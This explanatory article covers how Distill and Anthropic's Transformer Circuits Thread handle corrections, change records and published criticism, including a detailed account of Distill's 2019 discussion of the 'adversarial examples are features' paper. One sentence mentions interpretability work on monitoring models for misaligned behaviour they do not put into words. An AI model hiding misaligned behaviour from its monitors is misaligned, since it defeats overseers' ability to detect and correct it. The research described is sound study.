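# How Distill and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread correct, update and comment on their published research

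## The two publications and the ways a published result can be revised

Distill was a peer-reviewed web journal of machine learning that ran from 2016 to 2021. Many of its articles had interactive diagrams. The Transformer Circuits Thread is a website where the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has published its research since December 2021. The team studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Both publications created ways to change an article, or collect criticism of it, after its release. How well these work depends on how soon the public learns of an error and whether people who read the original learn of it too.

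### Distill, 2016 to 2021

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then researchers at Google Brain, formally launched Distill on 20 March 2017. It had already run informally for several months, which is why its front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, gives 2016 as the starting year. Carter and Olah (2017) argued in *Distill* that machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences but none for explanations and interactive graphics, so the people who made them got little academic credit. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research supported the launch, but the journal was independent. Nielsen (2017), a member of the steering committee, wrote in *Distill* that the ideal article would join text, code and data so that a reader could alter a model and watch what happened.

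According to Distill's guide for authors, review had three stages. An editor judged whether a submission suited the journal, and outside reviewers then gave detailed criticism. In the third stage, which began at publication and had no end date, readers could raise objections on GitHub, a site that stores code and records every change to it. Each article had its own repository there, and its reviews were published with it. *Distill Update 2018* reported that by August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers and drawn over a million readers, with an average of 23 citations per paper.

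Distill's difficulty was its editors' workload, not a lack of readers. The editors were volunteers with research jobs, and in 2018 they estimated that helping authors could take 20 to 80 hours per article. They withdrew the mentoring policy that year, but the workload remained a strain. On 2 July 2021 they announced a one-year pause, which has since become indefinite.

*Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) gives several reasons for the journal's hiatus. An editor who had coached an author for tens of hours then had to decide whether to accept the article. When editors published in the journal, people accused it of existing to promote them, even if someone at arm's length had made the decision, and the editorial team held back several editors' articles that it considered valuable. The editors also doubted the journal's purpose. The founders had expected a journal's label to win recognition for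 unusual work, but four years later the editors thought that liberal institutions gave that recognition anyway and conservative ones still withheld it. Their review process had also become nearly as slow as an ordinary journal's.

In the editorial, the editors also wrote that they were unsure that journal review finds many errors, and suspected that the effort would do more good on important or controversial papers. They based this on their discussion articles, in which invited researchers comment on one paper and its authors reply. The 2019 discussion concerned a disputed paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. The editors had found that reviewers spend "orders of magnitude more energy" when the paper matters and the review counts as a contribution. This was their impression and was not based on a count of errors. They recommended self-publication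 for most papers.

### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Olah did that at Anthropic less than six months later. On the front page of Anthropic's new website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team writes that it would previously have submitted to Distill, and that with the journal on hiatus it was copying the researcher David Ha, who had made websites for his research projects. The name also comes from Distill. From March 2020 to April 2021, the journal ran a series called the Circuits thread, in which researchers tried to reverse-engineer vision models. Anthropic's Thread lists that series as its first entry.

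*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Thread's first full paper, ends with a section for comments and replications. Elhage and colleagues credit the original Circuits thread and Distill's "Discussion Article experiment" as models for this section. Like Distill, the Thread publishes comments from other researchers and updates from the authors, but it has no outside editor. Distill's policy allowed its moderators to display a serious objection in an article's margin if the author failed to address it, whereas Anthropic, whose staff wrote the paper, also runs the Thread. That leaves informal review, which the Distill editors had praised as faster and more constructive than official review. Elhage and colleagues thank several correspondents, including Martin Wattenberg and Jeff Wu, for detailed feedback.

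Since May 2023 the team has also published Circuits Updates, collections of short, preliminary notes. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists 19 of them up to June 2026, and another followed that October. These posts now open by asking readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a substantial move over the previous year from the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms towards work with a nearer safety use, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words. This shift may leave less time to revisit old papers, though it could also give the team new reasons to reread them.

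### Heads, features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The Thread's papers study the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer takes in those numbers and adds something to them.

An attention head is the component that moves information between tokens. Take a letter that mentions "Mrs Okafor" in its first line and, in its last, has got as far as "Mrs". A head can put most of its weight on the earlier "Okafor" and copy it forward, and the model then predicts the right surname. In symbols, the head adds to token *i* the quantity

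Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of numbers at token *j*, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and the matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Where the head copies from (A) and what it copies (the matrices) are separate matters, which is one of the main points Elhage and colleagues make.

A head in an earlier layer marks every token with the identity of the token before it. "Okafor" is therefore marked as coming after "Mrs", and the later head finds it by matching on that mark. Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head. Attention-head composition is the degree to which one head reads what an earlier head wrote, and a software bug distorted this quantity in one of their diagrams.

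A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this passage is about cats". Features are usually pictured as directions. Astral Codex Ten's lay guide, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, gives the example of a model with three neurons whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the subject is cats. Those numbers define a direction, and a passage about cats moves the model's state along it. A feature's name is a guess by whoever inspected the examples that activate it. According to the same guide, researchers who looked more closely found that a feature they had taken to mean "God" might activate on anything vaguely religious, or on text with no visible connection.

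Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. There are far more combinations than neurons, since 100 neurons form 4,950 different pairs. The combinations can overlap as long as few features are active at once. Because they overlap, a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features and looks meaningless by itself. One often-cited neuron in an image model fires for both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars.

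In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had helped to draft Distill's farewell editorial, disputed that example, arguing that the fox-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, he judged that about 70% had one main meaning; in 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues more generally that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2021 framework paper, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. The blogger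 thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is solid but oversold, and warns that the old and new percentages are not directly comparable. If Cammarata is even partly right, some of the Thread's best-known papers rest on evidence that researchers misread.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the tool that researchers built on the superposition hypothesis. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. The task resembles tasting a soup and naming its ingredients: the pantry holds thousands of jars, the soup contains eight, and the list is good if somebody could cook the soup again from it. In its basic form the training minimises

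‖x − Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where x is the activation, dᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction and the second punishes long ingredient lists, with λ setting the balance between them. Some jars end up never leaving the shelf. These are dead features, and they waste capacity.

To study a model's misbehavior, a team runs an SAE over the transcript and looks at which features were active. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a chatbot that answers 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 that contains no 9. A standard SAE, which works one token at a time, mostly returned features for digits and arithmetic. The top feature from their variant, which first averages over the whole reply, was one for wrong answers to number puzzles. Choices like this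 affect what a feature appears to represent, so a better training recipe can cast doubt on results from an earlier one.

### Forms of revision

An erratum is a published notice that a specific statement, figure or formula was wrong. A result can also be extended, replaced or disputed. These processes differ mostly in who can start them and where the new material appears.

| Form | Who can start it | Where it appears | What a first-time reader sees | What a returning reader sees |
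|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | The authors, or whoever runs the site | In the text of the original | The new version only | A page that seems unchanged |
| In-place correction with a visible note | The authors or an editor, often after a reader's report | On the page of the original | The claim and its correction | The note, if they come across it |
| Appended comment | The authors, or an outside researcher with the site's consent | Below the article | The comment, if they read that far | The comment, if they scroll down again |
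| Separate update with a forward link | The authors, or a critic whom the original's owner agrees to link | On a new page, with a link from the old one | The old claim and a link | The same, if they notice the link |
| Separate update without a forward link | Anyone | On a new page | The old claim | The old claim |
| Discussion article | Editors, who invite the commenters | As an article of its own | The old claim, plus a link if the original's owner adds one | The same |

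Real cases don't always fit neatly into one row of the table. When the text of a Distill article changed without a note, the edit was silent for someone reading the page, but GitHub kept a public record for anyone who knew to look. Elhage and colleagues thank three readers by name for reporting typos and broken links without listing them, so readers know the page had errors but not where. Readers don't need a notice for a corrected comma, but they do need one for a changed number, because otherwise someone who quoted the old number can't find out why it no longer matches.

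Where a correction appears can matter as much as its form. The same paper corrects its composition diagram with a visible note that shows the old and new plots together. This counts as an in-place correction, but the note is in the comment section at the end of a very long page, so a reader who came only for the diagram may never see it.

Separate updates, by contrast, are easy to write, but the original won't mention them unless somebody edits it. In July 2025 Olah returned to the 2021 framework in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The summary of follow-up research at the foot of the 2021 page is dated February 2023, so it cannot mention that note. Cammarata's argument is also a separate update, written by an outsider on another company's website, and the Thread's papers could link to it only with Anthropic's consent.

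The discussion article is the only form meant to present critics and authors side by side, and it depends on an editor willing to organise it. Distill has no such editor while it is on hiatus.

### Disclosure lag and reach

Disclosure lag is the time from the publication of a claim to the first public notice that the claim is wrong, incomplete or superseded. It consists of the time until somebody finds the problem and the time they then take to disclose it. A publishing format can shorten the second part most directly, but the dates on a website usually show only the total.

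Reach is the share of the original's readers who learn of the correction. A short lag helps, because fewer people will have read the uncorrected version, but it doesn't guarantee wide reach. Suppose that 10,000 people eventually read a paper. If the team publishes a separate update after a week, with no link from the original, and one reader in ten follows the team's updates, the reach is 10%. Now suppose the team instead waits a year and then puts a note at the top of the original page. By then 6,000 people have read the paper, and 5% of them, or 300, come back to it. Another 4,000 arrive for the first time. If four in five of those 4,300 visitors notice the note, 3,440 people learn of the correction, a reach of 34%, which is more than three times that of the faster correction.

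The figures are invented, but data on Distill articles suggests that few readers may follow a link. Some of the articles linked to notebooks, pages of code in which readers could rerun an experiment in the browser, and about 3% of the readers who viewed those articles opened one. The comparison is rough because opening a notebook is more work than reading a correction. If only 3% of the 4,300 visitors followed a bare link to a later paper, about 130 people would learn what had changed. If the link text states the correction ("the composition scores in this figure are wrong"), readers can learn of it without clicking.

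Neither arrangement does much for the 5,700 early readers who never return to the page. They may already have cited the result or built an experiment on it, and they will learn of a note on the original only through some other channel, such as a feed, a newsletter or a colleague.

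## Distill's editable articles and public change records

Authors and editors could change a Distill article at any time after publication. Distill wrote in 2018 that it had taken this practice from software engineering. The practice makes it easy to fix small errors and equally easy to edit an article without telling readers.

### From a reader's report to a rebuilt page

At the foot of the article, under the heading "Updates and Corrections", Distill asks readers who find a mistake to create an issue on GitHub. An issue is a public message attached to a repository, with a number, a date and its author's account name. Creating one requires a free account, which is probably more of an obstacle for a biologist than for a programmer. Readers who can edit the source may instead send a pull request, a proposed edit that the repository's owners can accept or refuse. By 2018 readers had sent Distill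 pull requests for typos, made more thorough editing passes and started discussions with authors.

Somebody with rights to the repository then has to make the correction. According to Distill's instructions to authors, the simplest article's repository holds a single HTML file and perhaps some images. Larger articles have more parts. The instructions in a copy of the journal's example article on GitHub put the text in one file and the code that starts the diagrams in another, so correcting a sentence and correcting a figure are separate jobs. Distill publishes an article by merging the journal's styling into the author's files and serving the result. It presumably has to repeat this for a correction, since readers see the finished page and not the source. The new page replaces the old one under the same DOI, the permanent identifier that libraries and citation databases use, and somebody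 closes the issue.

None of these steps puts a note on the page. An author who wants one has to write it.

### What the list of changes shows

Some footers have a second link, which shows all changes since first publication, as in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016). The 2018 editorial, the 2021 hiatus notice and *Robust Feature Leakage*, a short comment by Goh (2019), have only the invitation to create an issue. Two of these are editorials and the third is a comment, so they may not be typical of research articles from the same years. Without the link to changes, a reader has to find the repository and search its history.

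The link probably leads to GitHub's comparison page. GitHub (2010) described the page at launch as starting with a list of commits in date order. A commit is a saved batch of edits with a short description by whoever made it. The page then shows one combined comparison of everything that differs between the two dates, followed by any comments.

Non-programmers can follow some edits in the change record more easily than others. If an author changes "variance" to "standard deviation" in a caption, the old line appears in red and the new one in green, with some HTML around the words, and a patient reader can follow the change. If the author corrects the width of a curve in a diagram, the red line might be `width = sigma` and the green one `width = sigma * Math.sqrt(1 - rho * rho)`. That edit matters much more, but only someone who knows both JavaScript and the formula will see why.

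The combined comparison also omits changes that were later reversed, because it compares only the first state with the last. If an author changed a number in March and restored it in May, neither edit appears, although both commits are in the list above. Large repositories can also make changes to the text harder to find. The repository for Distill's *Feature Visualization* article takes up 724 megabytes, according to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. Very little of that is text, so a reader looking for one altered sentence may have to scroll past many changes to other files.

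### Errors on record

Distill's own accounts contain hardly any substantive errata. The 2018 editorial mentions typo fixes but names no corrected claim. It singles out Goh (2017), *Why Momentum Really Works*, an explanation of a method that speeds up training, as an article whose updates readers can trace, but doesn't describe the updates. Neither the hiatus notice nor Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists errata, and Olah and Carter's article page has no correction notice. None of these sources documents a completed correction with the error, who reported it, and when it was reported and fixed.

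A lack of correction notices is not evidence that Distill's articles had few errors. If an author corrected a formula in 2018 without a notice, the change is recorded in that article's repository, and Distill had 55 repositories by June 2024. Both reviewers and readers posted issues in these repositories. Olah, posting on Hacker News as colah3, described the issues on the momentum article as a partial record of the editors' feedback, which had taken them "many tens of hours". A complaint there about a confusing diagram may therefore concern a draft that the public never saw.

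Readers reported all the errors that have names and dates attached, and nobody had marked any of them as resolved. Two concern *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes*, a tutorial published on 2 April 2019 about a method for predicting unknown values along with a margin of uncertainty.

On 7 September 2021, a reader using the name ngharrison reported to Distill that the article used the terms "standard deviation" and "variance" inconsistently. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so a prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. The usual 95% band extends about 1.0 either side of that prediction. A reader who mistakes 0.25 for the standard deviation will draw a band half as wide and overestimate the prediction's certainty.

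The second report, by mak2508 on 2 February 2024, is about a diagram of a bell-shaped distribution over two quantities, X and Y. The marginal distribution describes X when one ignores Y, and the conditional distribution describes X once one has learned the value of Y. According to the report, the diagram gives both the same variance. For two quantities with correlation ρ, the correct relation is

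Var(X | Y) = (1 − ρ²) · Var(X)

With Var(X) = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the conditional variance is 0.36. It equals Var(X) only when ρ is zero, in which case Y gives no information about X. If the reader is right and the diagram's quantities are correlated, the figure hides the fact that conditioning on data narrows the uncertainty. The whole method depends on this, since a Gaussian process makes its predictions by conditioning.

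Both reports were still open in June 2024, along with an older one about confusing notation. These two are more serious than typos, but neither would overturn a research finding. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the 2024 report is number 75. Since 20 items were still open, about 55 had been closed. Items can be closed after a fix, a refusal or the end of a review conversation, so at most about 55 led to repairs.

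Tutorials seem to attract most of the reports. In June 2024, the repository for the Gaussian process article had 19 open issues, and the one for a tutorial on graph neural networks had 20. Four repositories from the Circuits thread on vision models had six in total. Tutorials may have more readers, but they also contain mathematics that a student can check by hand, whereas disputing what a neuron in a vision model detects requires running the experiment again. If ease of checking explains the difference, the footer's invitation worked best where errors were easiest to find and less well for the research claims that later papers built on.

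### What the DOI carries

Distill's citation for Olah and Carter's article (DOI 10.23915/distill.00001) lists the authors, title, journal, year, web address and DOI, but no version or revision date. The entry for Goh's momentum article in the ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, also omits these. Two people who cite the same Distill article three years apart therefore write identical references, even if an author rewrote a formula in between. To find out which formula the first person saw, a reader has to match the date of the first citation to the article's commit history.

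The 2 at the end of the DOI for Goh's 2019 comment (00019.2) marks the comment's place among the responses in that year's discussion article, not a second version.

Distill collected each month's articles into an issue and each year's issues into a volume, but its rules for libraries don't cover revised versions. According to the rules, the Internet Archive keeps independent copies. These may suit non-programmers better than GitHub does because they show the page as readers saw it, but they help only if the Archive saved the page both before and after the edit.

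Other journals have handled this with separate notices. In *Errata, corrections, and retractions*, a journal hosted by Université Paris Cité promises to publish a citable notice for a serious error, link the notice and the article to each other, and display any updates prominently on the article's page. It allows typos to be corrected directly. Similarly, under *Post-publication changes*, a journal policy on the software site RForge, cosmetic changes that don't affect meaning need no formal notice, but authors must discuss any other change with the editors. Citation databases can index a separate notice, but not an edit to a page whose DOI stays the same.

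### Corrections after July 2021

In its hiatus notice of 2 July 2021, Distill said that papers already under review would go ahead, authors could add to their existing threads, and the editors might publish an occasional commentary. The editors set no rule for corrections. They wrote that keeping the journal "in its present state" was better than running it with weaker editing, but this argument concerned the quality of new work and did not rule out corrections. In the notice's footer, Distill still invites readers to create an issue, and people continued to report errors, although the journal had not promised to respond.

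Some work continued after the notice. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) appeared exactly two months later, and its repository was last updated in April 2022.

In June 2024, the first page of GitHub's list of Distill's repositories showed the 30 with the most recent uploads, which GitHub calls pushes. Of these, 29 had a push after the hiatus began, but the times of the pushes suggest that people were not still maintaining the articles. Six of the repositories received their last push within two hours of one another in the early morning of 9 December 2022, and each had between 13 and 15 pull requests waiting. People correcting six unrelated articles would not produce that pattern. A more likely cause is an automatic service that proposes updates to outdated software libraries and uploads a copy of the code for each proposal.

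Counts of open issues and pull requests need the same caution. Excluding the journal's template, example article and drafts site, the first page lists 27 repositories, with 122 open issues and 237 open pull requests. Most of the pull requests probably come from software as well. The repository for an article on curve circuits, for example, had 19 open pull requests, no open issues and two stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Catalogues that count pull requests as issues overstate the number of complaints. Ecosyste.ms lists 11 open issues for the feature visualization article, but GitHub shows three issues and eight pull requests. The 122 issues are the better measure, though they include questions and suggestions as well as errors.

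The repository for an article on why AI safety needs social scientists looks different. Its last push was on 30 March 2024 and it had nothing outstanding, which may mean that someone was still maintaining it. The push date alone isn't enough to tell whether the article's text changed.

Distill's articles could still be edited after 2021, but there is little sign that anyone was responsible for doing so. The last push to the Gaussian process repository, which may have been automated, came in January 2023, and ngharrison's report, then sixteen months old, stayed open. The other 25 repositories are on the second page of the list, which runs from newest to oldest, so their last pushes presumably came before May 2021. Any errors in those articles had probably stood uncorrected since before the hiatus.

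### A full history without a notice

With a public history, nobody has to trust the authors. Anyone who suspects that a number has changed can see when, and which account changed it, and the record includes edits that no author would have thought worth announcing. Keeping the record takes no extra work from the authors, so it doesn't depend on their candour or memory. *Open collaborative writing with Manubot*, which presents a tool for writing papers on the same principle, adds that tracking every change gives contributors better credit. This also applies to Distill readers who send pull requests, which keep the sender's name.

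A good objection to relying on public change records is that almost nobody reads a code comparison. Readers won't look for a change unless they suspect one, and those who most need to see a correction are the ones who don't suspect it. A complete history also shows a corrected comma as prominently as a corrected result, unless whoever made the edit described it well.

A dated sentence at the foot of the article, such as "The conditional curve in this diagram was too wide before 3 May," would have met most of this objection and taken a few minutes to write. Sceptics could also have checked the history for substantive edits that the notes left out, since authors who decide for themselves which of their edits are cosmetic will sometimes be too lenient. Distill had already done the harder work of keeping a repository for every article, but it never required these notes.

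The issue list, however, stayed in use after Distill stopped taking new work. Mak2508's report about a diagram came two and a half years later and was public the day it was filed. The diagram hasn't changed, but anyone who checks the list can learn that it is in doubt. In an ordinary journal, a reader's letter about a faulty diagram stays in an editor's inbox until the editor acts, and it may stay there for good if the editors leave.

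## Distill's 2019 discussion of a disputed paper on adversarial examples

An issue list contains only what readers notice and report. In the summer of 2019, Distill's editors instead asked for criticism through a discussion article on a widely debated paper. The commenters narrowed several of the paper's claims, but every experiment they repeated worked.

### The paper and its two experiments

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, all at MIT, argues that image classifiers fail on pictures with changes too small for a person to see because those changes alter real patterns in the picture. People can't see these patterns, but they help to predict what the picture shows, and a classifier learns them because its training rewards only accuracy. Many researchers had previously attributed the failures to flaws in the models, such as overfitting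 to a limited training set.

In the paper, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, which is broader than the features inside a language model. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

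average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Furriness survives tiny changes to the pixels, but a faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of cats may not, because an adversary can reverse it.

The best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class and altered the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. With randomly chosen target classes, the new classifier got 63.3% of the test photographs right. When the target was always the next class in the list, so that every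 dog was labelled "frog", it got 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%, and ordinary training scores 95.3%. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, a larger collection, the figures were 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for shifted ones.

The test with shifted labels is harder. Images that look like dogs are labeled as frogs, for example, so a classifier that relied on what people can see would get almost every test photograph wrong. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes.

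The other experiment started from a classifier that had been trained on attacked images and so resisted attacks fairly well. For each training photograph, the researchers picked another at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust classifier's second-to-last layer as the training photograph did. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images in the ordinary way. It classified 85.4% of unaltered test images correctly, 48.2% under a weak attack and 21.9% under an attack twice as strong. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 4.5% under the weak attack and zero under the stronger one. Training directly on attacked images works much better (70.9% under the stronger attack), but the experiment showed that changing only the data can make a classifier more robust.

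### From invitation to joint publication

Ferenc Huszár, a researcher who discusses papers on his blog, had suggested the format to Distill. The main article, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), explains that the editors thought an organised forum would make more researchers feel free to spend time on other people's work. They were also particularly worried about this field, because researchers who test a defence must also play the attacker, and even careful ones can accidentally use a weak attack and wrongly conclude that the defence is robust.

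Chris Olah ran the discussion and edited the comments, and Ludwig Schubert, another editor, assembled the pieces. They invited some people who were already working on the paper's results and others who were experts in the subject. The commenters and the paper's authors exchanged arguments before anything was published. Some commenters spent weeks on new experiments, and the authors ran new experiments too. Some commenters changed their minds about non-robust features, a few of them more than once.

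Distill published the discussion on 6 August 2019, 92 days after the paper first appeared. Six researchers wrote six comments, and the paper's six authors replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Each comment has its own DOI, as do the replies and the discussion as a whole, so a later paper can cite a single criticism and credit its author. Citing the whole discussion gives less clear credit. Its byline lists all twelve participants alphabetically, so the short citation, "Engstrom et al.", names Logan Engstrom, who co-wrote the disputed paper, rather than any of the commenters.

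The editors also reported that Gabriel Goh of OpenAI and Preetum Nakkiran of Harvard and OpenAI, both sceptical at first, had each rewritten the relabelling experiment from scratch and got it to work. Goh reproduced it with random and with shifted labels. Nakkiran reproduced the shifted-label version under two kinds of attack and found that the result held under many variations in the set-up. He checked the robust-data experiment less thoroughly. He trained models on the images that the authors had released, and the models seemed to have some robustness, but he didn't rebuild the images. No attempt at replication failed, and the editors gave much of the credit to the authors' release of their code, models and data.

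### Goh on leakage

Goh suspected that part of the relabelling result arose because the tiny changes contained faint traces of ordinary, robust cues, which the new classifier could learn from. He called this robust feature leakage.

The authors' reply gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by at most 0.1. That is far too little to change a cat's value to a dog's, so the feature is robust. If the images are given random labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label. But the attack pushes every image slightly towards its new label, so images labelled "cat" average a little higher on the feature than images labelled "dog". A classifier can learn this small difference and use it to classify real cats and dogs.

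To measure the effect, Goh took the ten features of a robustly trained linear classifier. Because they are linear, he could prove their robustness by calculation. He trained a new linear classifier on these features alone. With random labels, it got 23.5% of ordinary test photographs right, well above the 10% expected from guessing. With shifted labels, it got 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the random-label result should be treated with caution and that the shifted-label result was better supported. He also called 23.5% a weak lower bound, since more complex robust features might leak more.

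Goh's comment seems to contain an error. It gives the leakage as 23.5% "out of 88%", but in the paper's table the classifier trained on randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 images scores 63.3%, and 87.9% is the score for the ImageNet subset. Unless an earlier version of the table had a different figure, Goh read the wrong column. With the right figure, robust cues alone reach 37% of the classifier's accuracy instead of 27%, or about a quarter if one first subtracts the 10% that guessing would score from both scores. The error makes the leakage look smaller than it was but doesn't affect his conclusion. Although the comment went through an editor and the paper's authors, the published page still says 88%.

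The authors accepted the criticism of the random-label data. They wrote that they had built the shifted-label version partly to rule out leakage, because in that version the robust cues point to the wrong answer and a small change cannot reverse them.

### Nakkiran on adversarial examples that don't transfer

An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed that this happens because both classifiers learn the same imperceptible features. To support this, they trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. The designs that learned most from those images were also the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for another classifier.

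Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that fool one classifier and hardly any others. The standard attack changes an image step by step in whatever direction makes the target class more likely. If the target is "plane" and the picture shows a dog, the attack may make the picture slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky, and so add a real cue for planes. To keep such cues out, Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers fᵢ of the same design from different random starting points, and searched for changes that minimise

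L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

where L is a classifier's error on image x for the class in question. The first term pushes the classifier under attack towards the wrong answer, and the second holds the other ten to the right one. A real cue for planes would mislead those ten as well, so the search steers away from it.

He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with his own images and with standard ones. Some of his attacks limited the change to each pixel value, and others limited the total size of the change.

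| Attack | Limit on | Success on the original classifier | Success on a new classifier | New classifier trained on the images: gives true class | Gives shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | Each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard | Total change | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | Total change | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

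The last two columns show how a classifier labels ordinary photographs after training only on shifted-label images. It gives the true class if it learned from the imperceptible changes, but calls dogs frogs if it learned from what people can see. After training on Nakkiran's images, it almost always did the second, so the imperceptible changes contained nothing useful to learn. They were bugs in the sense of the paper's title, and the standard attack simply tends to find features.

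Nakkiran added a toy problem with images that are all black or all white, a little random noise in each pixel, and wrong labels on 10% of them. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can tell the two apart even if an adversary changes every pixel by 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The data had no fragile patterns, so overfitting must have caused the weakness. He also thought the paper's definition of a non-robust feature was vacuous, because every data distribution has features that meet it.

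The authors replied that they had meant that some, not all, adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a model's bugs would not remove the problem. They also thought his result supported their paper. Images that don't transfer between models are also not useful for training, as their account of transfer predicts, and when they added his images to their plot of the five network designs, the new point fell on the trend line.

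One part of the reply fits Nakkiran's numbers less well. The authors pointed out that classifiers trained on their shifted-label images favour the imperceptible cues over the visible ones, and argued that small traces left by the attack could not produce this. When Nakkiran limited the total change to an image, the classifier favoured the imperceptible cues, by 33.2% to 27.3%. With a limit on each pixel instead, it favoured the visible ones, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The paper's experiment also limited the total change, to a fifth of what Nakkiran allowed, so its result stands, but the preference seems to depend on the attack. Each comment received one published reply, and nobody in the discussion addressed this.

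### Wallace on learning from wrong labels

The altered images may not be necessary. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it was right about 63% of the time. He had it label all 50,000 unaltered training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, along with their wrong labels. A new classifier trained only on these got 49.7% of the test photographs right, more than the 43.7% in the disputed paper's shifted-label experiment.

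For his strangest result, he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then had it label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothes and these nonsensical labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. When he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothes pictures to match the digits, it recognised 94.5%.

Wallace explains the paper's result as a case of model distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels are a trained model's errors, so they carry information about how that model classifies images. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field as a frog. A second model trained on that error learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

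The authors accepted the experiments and disputed the inference. Their results held even when the new classifier had a different design from the original, so it couldn't have been copying the original's weights. They argued that it must have copied the features the original used, which would help on new photographs only if those features were useful, as their paper claimed. They also used Nakkiran's images to answer Wallace. Like Wallace's images, Nakkiran's carry labels that the original classifier agrees with, yet a new classifier learned nothing about the true classes from them, so labels that match a model's errors are not enough to teach those classes. This seems right, and it is the best example of what an edited discussion can do that separate blog posts usually don't, which is to use one critic's experiment to settle part of another's objection.

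Still, Wallace did weaken the paper's most striking evidence. The high score of a classifier trained on "mislabelled" images seems much less mysterious given that a classifier can learn just as well from ordinary mistakes.

### The other three comments

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that a linear feature's usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty, which grows with the permitted change and with the feature's sensitivity to it. He then gave two ways to build a useful, non-robust feature. The first combines many weak, fragile signals, which is what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The second mixes a robust cue, such as furriness, with a meaningless, fragile pattern. The mixture is useful and non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, although everything useful in it is robust.

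This is a flaw in the definition, and the authors agreed, but they argued that their shifted-label experiment rules out such mixtures in practice. An attack on the mixture would flip only the meaningless part, and the solid cue would still point to the wrong label. A classifier that learned from that cue would therefore fail on the test photographs, but theirs did not.

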